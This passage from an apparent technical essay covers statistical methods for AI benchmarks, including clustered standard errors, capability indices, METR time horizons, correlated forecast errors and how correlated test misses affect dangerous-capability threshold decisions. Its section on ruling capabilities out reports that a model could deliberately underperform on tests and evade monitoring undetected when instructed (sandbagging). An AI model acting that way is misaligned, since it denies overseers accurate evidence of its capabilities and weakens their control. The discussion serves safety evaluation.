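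Better variance formulas can't fully make up for having too few clusters. *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression* (Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly, 2022) found that, in simulations with only five studies, some tests gave far too many false positives and others far too few, depending on the variance formula. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) developed a correction that removes more of the bias than standard methods do, but it could produce a negative variance in comparisons of two groups when one had only a few clusters.

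A different problem is that RVE can understate the standard error when one cluster dominates. Suppose nine of the 12 benchmarks test mathematics, the other types have one each, and each type's average gain is the same as before. The plain average rises to 1.34, close to the mathematics gain of 1.5. The mathematics residuals therefore shrink, and RVE with the simple correction gives a standard error of only 0.16. If types vary as much as they did in the example, the actual standard error of this average is about 0.29.

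CR2 and Satterthwaite degrees of freedom would reveal the problem. With a working model in which benchmarks of one type move together, the degrees of freedom fall to about 1, and the multiplier on the standard error rises to about 12. An interval this wide suggests that the average depends almost entirely on one type. If the gains are measured equally precisely, correlated-effects weights avoid this by giving each type the same total weight, which brings the average back to 1.025 and the standard error to 0.19.

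Tests can give too many false positives even with hundreds of clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which one cluster contained half the data. With 201 clusters, tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time. Large clusters are also common in practice. In *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023) found that 77% of the empirical articles they checked in two leading economics journals broke a condition on cluster size that the usual method requires.

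Comparisons between types need several clusters on each side. In the example, agent tasks appear to improve more slowly than the other three types, with an estimated difference of −0.17 logits. A regression with a column for agent tasks fits their average exactly, so their residuals add up to zero and the formula treats that average as if it had no error. The uncorrected standard error is 0.21, but the spread among the other three types suggests about 0.52. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more when one side of the comparison has only one cluster.

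A simple check is to leave out one type of benchmark at a time. The average gain is 0.87 without mathematics, 1.00 without coding, 1.17 without knowledge and 1.07 without agent tasks. Scores are rising whichever type is left out, but the estimated speed depends considerably on whether the table includes mathematics or knowledge.

### Bootstraps and hierarchical models

A cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling whole benchmark types. In the pairs version, the analyst draws four types at random from the original four, allowing repeats, so a draw might include mathematics twice and omit knowledge. The analyst then calculates the average gain for that draw and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form an interval.

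The bootstrap is easy to apply to complicated procedures, such as fitting a capability scale and then a trend, but it only resamples types already in the sample. The example allows only 35 combinations of types, and the bootstrap interval of about 0.73 to 1.35 understates the uncertainty as much as the uncorrected RVE interval does.

MacKinnon and colleagues prefer a version called the wild cluster bootstrap for most regressions. In its simplest form, it keeps every type but randomly multiplies all of each type's residuals by either 1 or −1. Four types allow only 16 patterns of signs, and two of them reproduce the observed result or its mirror image. The smallest meaningful two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/16, or 12.5%, however large the gains are. Choosing from six multipliers instead of two gives more patterns, but the data still contain only four types.

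A hierarchical Bayesian model describes the sources of variation explicitly. Each benchmark's gain is the sum of an overall average, a deviation for its type, a deviation for the benchmark itself and measurement error. Before seeing the data, the analyst also chooses a probability distribution, called a prior, for each unknown quantity. The model can also include developers and release periods, and it estimates a gain for each type, developer and period.

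A Bayesian model also addresses a weakness of the standard random-effects meta-analysis. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024) explain in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* that the usual interval is too narrow with few studies because it treats the estimated variation between studies as known. The Bayesian model instead averages over the plausible amounts of variation.

With four types, the prior largely determines how wide the interval is. If we ignore the small differences within types, a prior that fixes the standard deviation between types at 0.38 gives an interval of 0.66 to 1.39, while a prior that treats every standard deviation as equally likely gives 0.03 to 2.02.

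| Method applied to the same 12 gains | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All 12 treated as independent | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| Uncorrected RVE with a multiplier of 1.96 | 0.70 to 1.35 |
| Pairs cluster bootstrap | 0.73 to 1.35 |
| RVE with CR2 and 3 degrees of freedom | 0.42 to 1.63 |
| Bayesian, standard deviation between types fixed at 0.38 | 0.66 to 1.39 |
| Bayesian, every standard deviation equally likely | 0.03 to 2.02 |

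Hierarchical models usually assume that true effects follow a normal distribution. This assumption has little effect on the average but can greatly affect the range of individual results. *Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (Sui and Tipton, 2026) compares three distributions with the same average and variance. The chance of a negative effect is about 16% in the normal distribution, 10% in a skewed one and 27% in one with two peaks. Estimating how often progress stalls on a type of task would therefore require data on far more than four types.

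RVE is the best default for estimating an average gain because it makes fewer assumptions. A Bayesian model is worth adding when the analyst has real prior knowledge about how much types differ. The analyst can combine the two by taking the weights from a hierarchical model and the standard errors from RVE.

### Clustering of questions inside one benchmark

RVE accounts for relationships between benchmarks, but a separate kind of clustering, among questions within a benchmark, affects the precision of a single score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong.

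Miller's formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds the products of deviations for pairs of questions in the same group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions and *d* is a question's score minus the average score. The sum counts every pair of questions *i* and *j* in the same group once. If questions in a group are unrelated, the extra term is about zero.

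Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction ranged from slight to very large:

| Benchmark | What the questions share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Mathematics problem, in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Reading passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The corrected error should be used to compute *v*, the squared standard error that RVE uses to weight each gain. Suppose two models released a year apart both score near 75% on MGSM, with standard errors of 1.62 points. If the two errors are independent, the gain between the models has a standard error of about 0.12 logits. But their errors usually correlate because both models answer the same questions, so Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard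 error of the gain falls to about 0.09 logits.

These errors are much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.38 between types in the 12-benchmark example. Adding questions to each benchmark would make each gain more precise but would barely shorten the error bar on the overall average.

### When the clusters are not independent

RVE allows any correlation within a cluster but assumes none between clusters. Clustering by benchmark type probably violates this assumption, because one strong model release can raise scores on all four types.

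A positive correlation between types causes two errors at once. It makes the true uncertainty larger, because deviations no longer cancel when the analyst averages over types. It also makes the types look more alike, which lowers the estimated standard error. If every pair of types has errors that correlate at ρ, the correct standard error is larger than the RVE one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

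| Assumed correlation between types | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 to 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.30 to 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.04 to 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 2.37 |

The last interval includes zero, which means that one year's gains on four strongly related types provide little evidence of the usual pace. The 12 scores may still have risen that year. The analyst can't estimate the correlation between types from a single year, and so has to assume a value or use gains from many separate periods.

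RVE also does not remove shared bias. If training for the test had added 0.3 logits to every gain in the example, the average gain without it would have been 0.725, but the residuals and the standard error of 0.19 would have been the same.

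## Using correlated benchmarks to forecast capabilities

A strong shared factor makes it easier to predict one benchmark from others. If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.7 across models, scores on one explain 49% of the variance in another. Scores on three explain 61% and scores on nine explain 67%, so a few results provide most of the information that all nine would.

The drawback is that forecasts based on a shared factor tend to be wrong together. Suppose an analyst forecasts next year's scores on ten benchmarks, and each forecast has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten forecasts has an error of only 3.2 points. If the errors correlate at 0.7, it is

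$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.7}{10}} = 8.5$$

Averaging even an unlimited number of forecasts would leave an error of 8.4 points. Averaging cancels mistakes about particular benchmarks, but not a mistake about how fast AI is improving, because that mistake affects the forecasts for all ten benchmarks.

Correlated scores don't by themselves imply correlated forecast errors. If forecasters knew exactly how fast the shared factor would rise, their only errors would be specific to each benchmark.

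### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) represents the shared factor as one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark.

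Scores from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark put the two on a common scale. Suppose the old benchmark has a difficulty of 120, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 88% on the old benchmark has a capability of about 140. If it scores 27% on the new one, the new one's difficulty is about 150. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark then has a capability of about 160, even though nobody tested it on the old one.

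The same links also pass errors from one model's estimate to another's. If leaked questions had raised the first model's old score from 88% to 92%, the later model's estimate would also be about 4.5 points too high. The real index has many links, so isolated errors partly cancel out, but a bias shared by most of the older benchmarks would not.

#### The change to a Bayesian fit

In November 2026, Epoch AI began fitting the index with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) describes the new uncertainty estimates as better justified. The estimates also allow direct comparisons between models. Stewart reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities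 depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. For models stronger than GPT-4, the new method changed scores by only about one point on average.

The new method models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first clips those scores to 0.1% or 99.9%. This step is a weakness because the value that replaces 100% affects the index, as Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

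The sensitivity arises because the fit depends on the logit of each score, which is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a typical amount of noise (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for scores near 50%), a perfect score clipped to 99.9% would by itself put a model's estimated capability 21 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. The gap would be 17 points if the score were clipped to 99%, and 23 if it were clipped to 99.99%. A model's other scores reduce the effect, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, and they determine the latest part of the trend.

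#### Latest values and trend

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Stewart. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Lee had earlier put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so a published score can move by a few points as Epoch AI adds results and changes its method.

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. Based on data from 1 September 2026, the reasoning line predicted a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval and about five months ahead of the line.

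This is only weak evidence of a further acceleration. At least two records came after the fit, and if each of two records had a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one would do so is up to about 10%. The line also uses scores from before the Bayesian change.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress in a more concrete unit, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has about a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI can work on its own.

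The estimates became much less precise as models approached the limit of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 rate of slightly less than two doublings a year. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that their human completion times are often guesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

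Some errors affect many horizons at once. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines uncertainty in the human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

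Multiplying every horizon by the same number changes when the horizons reach a given level but not how fast they grow, so the doubling time is more stable. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by about eight months at the historical pace. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether they had.

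A more basic problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

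### Whether two accelerations are two findings

Epoch AI estimated that the record ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The two results would be only partly independent if the ECI included METR's tasks, or if both trends depended on the same models.

METR's tasks were not an input when the index launched, although *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions that Epoch AI might add them later. The models overlap considerably. Of the 33 models in the METR data that Epoch AI used, at least 26 also have an ECI in the same analysis. But the trends depend on the models that set records, and these overlap much less:

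| | ECI | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Models that set a record | 17 | 15 |
| Made by OpenAI | 10 | 9 |
| Set a record on both measures | GPT-4, o1, o3, GPT-5 | GPT-4, o1, o3, GPT-5 |

Epoch AI's ECI and METR's measure use different tasks and mostly different record-setting models, but those models come from a few developers who adopted similar training methods at about the same time. The results are nearly two independent findings that the best models really began improving faster in 2024, because an error in how Epoch AI links benchmarks or in METR's human completion times would affect only one of the measures.

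The accelerations in the ECI and METR's data are closer to one finding than two as evidence that AI progress tends to accelerate, or that the faster pace will last. Both probably reflect the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a change of pace in the ECI. If METR's data provided equally strong and independent evidence, the combined factor would be 32. But a second record of the same event adds very little evidence about future accelerations.

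The size and date of the acceleration are also uncertain. The 90% interval for the ECI speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, which includes the 1.4 times estimated for METR. The interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. It ends before the first reasoning models in September and METR's break in October, so the dates don't clearly support a single cause. Estimates for METR vary too. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, that is a speed-up of about 2.1 times, not 1.4.

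Fithian's result suggests that the METR figure could understate the change in ability. The record horizon rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, a range in which longer tasks were barely harder for AIs. Beyond that range, each doubling requires more ability, yet the horizon grew faster.

An additional measure may add little independent evidence if it overlaps with the others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and a mathematics index. But two components of the mathematics index, FrontierMath and a mock olympiad-qualifying exam called OTIS Mock AIME, are also inputs to the ECI. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures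 concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and use reinforcement learning, so progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

### How well a shared factor predicts

In 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws* by Ruan and colleagues used the shared factor to forecast capabilities. It estimated how a few capability components rise with training compute within each model family, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those components to success on a harder task. It found that scores on simpler benchmarks could predict how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents.

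*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later used the ECI's method to predict METR's horizons. It fitted the relationship between capability score and horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The capability score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks, so combining benchmarks helped. But the test held out models at random, so the fit included models both older and newer than the held-out ones, which made them easier to predict than models that don't exist yet.

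The same paper's trend provides such a test. Its estimated slope was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 ECI points apart on the current one, so the slope equals about 13 ECI points a year. Extending it from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives a forecast record of 166 to 167 in November 2026, or 170 at the upper end of the interval. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above both forecasts and about half a year of progress ahead of the central one. Later changes to the index could explain some of the gap. The interval also covered only uncertainty in the average pace, not how far individual models differ from the trend.

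Small errors in the factor can become large errors when it is converted to more familiar units, such as time horizon. In the paper's conversion formula, an extra 0.1 on the capability scale makes the horizon 45% longer. The paper forecast a capability score of about 4.4 by October 2028, and a time horizon of 17 weeks with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The assumed shape of the trend matters even more in long-range forecasts. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions for later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the three accelerating measures, but Epoch AI chose that division after seeing the acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes fit METR's data equally well. The time horizon reaches 125 years between June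 2031 and October 2033 (a 95% interval) if growth is exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if its logarithm follows a quadratic trend.

A correct forecast of the factor can still give a poor forecast for one benchmark. Epoch AI published expected scores for models at each level of the ECI and their actual scores. Eleven configurations had an ECI between 138 and 139.3, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME ranged from 36% to 74%. The two lowest scores came from Claude models without extended reasoning. The forecast errors therefore reflect models' lasting strengths and weaknesses as well as chance.

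The gap can be wider for practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the organisation's standard for employees.

### When many forecasts miss in the same direction

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

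Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

If ten forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are too low is about 1 in 1,000. If the errors correlate at 0.7, it is about 1 in 6. Suppose that forecasters with a lasting tendency to underestimate AI would make ten forecasts that are all too low 80% of the time. Seeing ten low forecasts would then multiply the odds that forecasters have this tendency by about 800 if the errors were independent, but by less than 5 if they correlated at 0.7.

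The errors in Todd's forecasts are probably not all independent, because the forecasts covered the same 18 months and the same unexpectedly capable models could both raise benchmark scores and attract more customers. A single error in the shared factor can also produce a large error on one benchmark. With ARC-AGI's slope, underestimating the ECI by 10 points would produce a forecast of 32% when the correct forecast was 79%. Explaining the whole gap between 32% and 94% would take an underestimate of about 17 points, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace, so an error specific to FrontierMath may have contributed.

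The forecasts missed for more than one reason, however. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt AI. The company leaders' optimism shows that people with different information or incentives could err in the other direction. A reasonable response is to raise the forecast of the shared factor somewhat and widen its range. Also correcting each benchmark forecast separately would count the same surprise twice.

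In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest AI time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within two months, the estimate for the best model had risen from about 5 hours to 12, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very imprecise, so it justified widening her forecast range as well as raising it.

### Building a forecast

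Suppose an analyst wants to forecast the best score on a new benchmark in December 2027. The benchmark has a difficulty of 179 and a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale.

1. **Forecast the factor.** Extending Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gives an ECI of about 183, and therefore an expected score of 60%. Starting from Fable 5.2's record instead and adding the same yearly gain gives 189 and a score of 73%. The analyst has to decide how much of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend will last. Here the forecast uses the line, with a standard error of 4 points. This is slightly more than the 3 points implied by Epoch AI's interval for November 2026, because the forecast looks further ahead.

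2. **Add error specific to the benchmark.** The 11 configurations with nearly equal ECI had OTIS Mock AIME scores with a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits. The analyst can use that until the new benchmark has enough results of its own. With a slope of 0.1, an error of 4 ECI points is 0.4 logits. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64 logits.

3. **Widen the range for a change in the factor itself.** The pace of progress changed by about 7 ECI points a year in 2024. If the analyst allows a one-in-four chance of an equally large speed-up at the start of the forecast year and the same chance of a slowdown, this adds a standard deviation of about 5 points, or 0.5 logits.

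| Errors included | Standard deviation in logits | 90% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Factor only | 0.40 | 44% to 74% |
| Factor and benchmark | 0.64 | 34% to 81% |
| Factor, benchmark and change of pace | 0.81 | 28% to 85% |

What the factor measures can also change, because abilities that used to improve together may stop doing so. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, including one for agent tasks and one for scientific knowledge. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifted the forecast dates for AI matching groups of people by a few months to years. An analyst forecasting performance on an agent task should therefore repeat the forecast with a factor fitted to similar tasks and widen the range if the two forecasts disagree.

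For ten benchmarks like this one, the analyst should simulate the factor and its pace once per trial, use those values for all ten, and draw only the benchmark-specific errors separately. With the numbers above, the ten forecast errors correlate at about 0.62. Averaging the forecasts therefore reduces the error only from 0.81 to 0.66 logits, whereas it would fall to 0.26 if the errors were independent.

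## Deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who may use a model. A forecast can give a range, but a developer about to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer about whether it has crossed the threshold. The decision usually draws on several tests, which together provide less evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

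### How developers set thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective from July) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) define their thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do, without specifying any test score.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A further threshold covers replacing the rare specialists needed for new weapons. | High: giving novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people. |
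| Cybersecurity | No separate threshold | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: doing this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
| AI research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: helping each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Critical: outperforming human researchers, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |

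Neither policy gives a formula for combining test results. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, and its chief executive and a designated officer judge whether the argument is adequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the policy's first version instead tied each capability level to required protections and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

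OpenAI relies on automated tests that it can repeat for frequent releases, and it periodically checks them with deeper investigations. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, which senior management approves or rejects. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost no detail about the evaluations, so outsiders have to look for those details in the report on each model. OpenAI has since begun to replace the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

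The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in areas that include biology, cybersecurity and AI research. It sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests so that a model triggers an alert before it reaches a critical level. This safety margin guards against progress between tests, but it offers less protection if the tests understate what the model can already do.

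### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A single break-in to a well-defended system is enough to show that a model has the capability, if the testers understand how it happened. A failure proves much less, because someone with better prompts, better tools or more attempts might succeed. To rule a capability out, a developer needs good reason to believe that nobody could get the model to do the task.

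OpenAI went through both stages with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This was a statement about missing reassurance. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold, and the evidence was of several kinds:

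- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. They were all in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
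- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

The perfect ExploitBench score is weak evidence by itself because leaked answers could explain it, but they can't explain attacks that use previously unknown flaws. The expert assessments also don't depend on a grading program that might be faulty, because the attack either takes over the computer or it doesn't. These results therefore support one another much better than three public benchmark scores would. The threshold requires success against "many" well-defended systems, but OpenAI describes only a few, so deciding whether the model had crossed it still required judging how far the ability extends.

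Faulty evaluation software can make a model look less or more capable than it is. Berriche and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a set of cybersecurity questions. The benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service running the model didn't accept limits below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The model got 0.3% only because the scoring program found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a 16-token limit, it scored 81.4%. On another task, Gemma-4 scored 100% because the program ignored the 998 of 1,000 answers it couldn't read, and the remaining two were correct.

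Tests could also miss a dangerous capability because the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform and evade monitoring, it could do so undetected. OpenAI found no general tendency to misuse this ability, as Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But a model that did sandbag could fail every test at once. The 2025 framework calls for finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

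### How often several tests miss together

Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five fail to detect it with probability

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that in 10% of cases a shared cause, such as weak elicitation, makes all five miss. Each test can still have a miss rate of 20%, if it misses 11% of the time when the shared cause is absent. The chance that all five miss is then about 10%, some 300 times higher than before. The developer could not tell these two situations apart from the tests' individual miss rates.

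The joint miss rate stays at 10% even with ten or a hundred tests of the same kind, because weak elicitation causes all of them to miss the capability together. Halving how often elicitation is weak would halve the joint miss rate.

False alarms work the other way. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and any one positive result triggers safeguards, five independent tests flag

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 23\%$$

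of safe models. If the tests always raise false alarms together, they flag only 5%. Correlation therefore makes the rule of acting on any positive test cheaper, as well as less protective.

A developer could require more than one positive result. The table compares three rules. In the "shared" columns, a common cause makes all five tests miss the same 10% of dangerous models, and another makes all five flag the same 3% of safe ones. Each test still misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones in total.

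| Positive tests needed | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03% | 10.0% | 23% | 13% |
| Two | 0.7% | 10.1% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Three | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

When test results share causes, requiring two positives instead of one barely increases misses and removes most false alarms. This holds only when the tests are equally good and measure the same thing. If one positive is an expert's working attack on a real system, waiting for a positive quiz result too would be a mistake.

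Five negative results should also reassure a developer much less when misses share a cause. If the model initially has a 10% chance of being dangerous, one negative test lowers this to 2.3%. Five independent negatives lower it to about 1 in 22,000, but five negatives with the shared causes above lower it only to 1.3%, or about 1 in 80.

Nobody can confirm a joint miss rate as low as 0.03% by direct measurement, which would mean running the whole set of tests on models already known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often every test misses. If at least one test caught each of 20 such models, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Showing that it was below 0.03% would take more than 9,000 models with no joint misses. A claim of near-certain detection therefore rests on the assumption that the tests fail independently, which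 the developer has to defend by explaining why they would fail for different reasons.

### What cybersecurity benchmarks share

In an audit of ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, Berriche and colleagues found that the first principal component explained 95% of the variance, which seems to show that the tasks nearly all measure the same thing. They conclude that most of the tasks separate the stronger models from the weaker ones along a single dimension.

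The calculation doesn't support that reading. Their table has one row per task and one column per model, and they standardised the columns, which gives every model the same average score and so removes the overall differences between strong and weak models before the analysis begins. PCA then treats the models as the variables, so a large first component means that the models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. With common test settings, for example, all ten scored between 85% and 96% on the CyberMetric quiz and at most 8% on a task that involved extracting attack techniques from reports.

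The published scores confirm that the 95% can't describe how similar the tasks are. Across the ten models, scores on two quizzes, SecEval and CyberMetric, correlate at 0.86. Scores on two analytical tasks, one from CTI-Bench on tracing a flaw to its underlying type and one from AthenaBench on choosing countermeasures, correlate at 0.68. But the four correlations between a quiz and an analytical task are only 0.21 to 0.37.

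The first component of these four tasks explains about 59% of their variance, which leaves 1.6 units unexplained if each task's variance counts as one unit. If one component explained 95% of the variance in all 23 tasks, only 1.1 units would be unexplained. Leaving out the other 19 tasks can't increase the unexplained amount, so the 59% and 95% figures are incompatible.

With ten models, the individual correlations are imprecise, and these four tasks don't prove that there are exactly two cybersecurity skills. In the audit, tasks with similar questions tended to rank the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two kinds of similarity. This also suggests that the tasks measure more than one ability, because the subject of the questions should matter little if a single ability determined performance.

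A bigger problem for a threshold decision is that these benchmarks leave out relevant abilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but over 95% of the questions in four of the eight benchmarks test knowledge. Unremarkable scores on all 23 tasks would give little evidence about whether a model can find and exploit such flaws.

### Whether general capability can stand in for a specific danger

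If one general factor drives most scores, a developer might skip the specialised tests and set the threshold on a general index. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gives this idea some support. Ren and colleagues measured general capability as the first principal component of models' scores on standard benchmarks, and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. More capable models also answered more questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But the models varied widely in ability, which strengthens such correlations, and multiple-choice knowledge is only part of what makes a model dangerous.

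Even a strong correlation leaves a lot of doubt about a single model. Suppose a dangerous skill correlates at 0.8 with general capability, both follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average for the skill. A model two standard deviations above average in general capability has a 25% chance of having crossed the threshold. At three standard deviations, the chance is 75%. A developer can therefore use a general index to decide which models to test first, but over a wide range of scores the index can't replace the tests.

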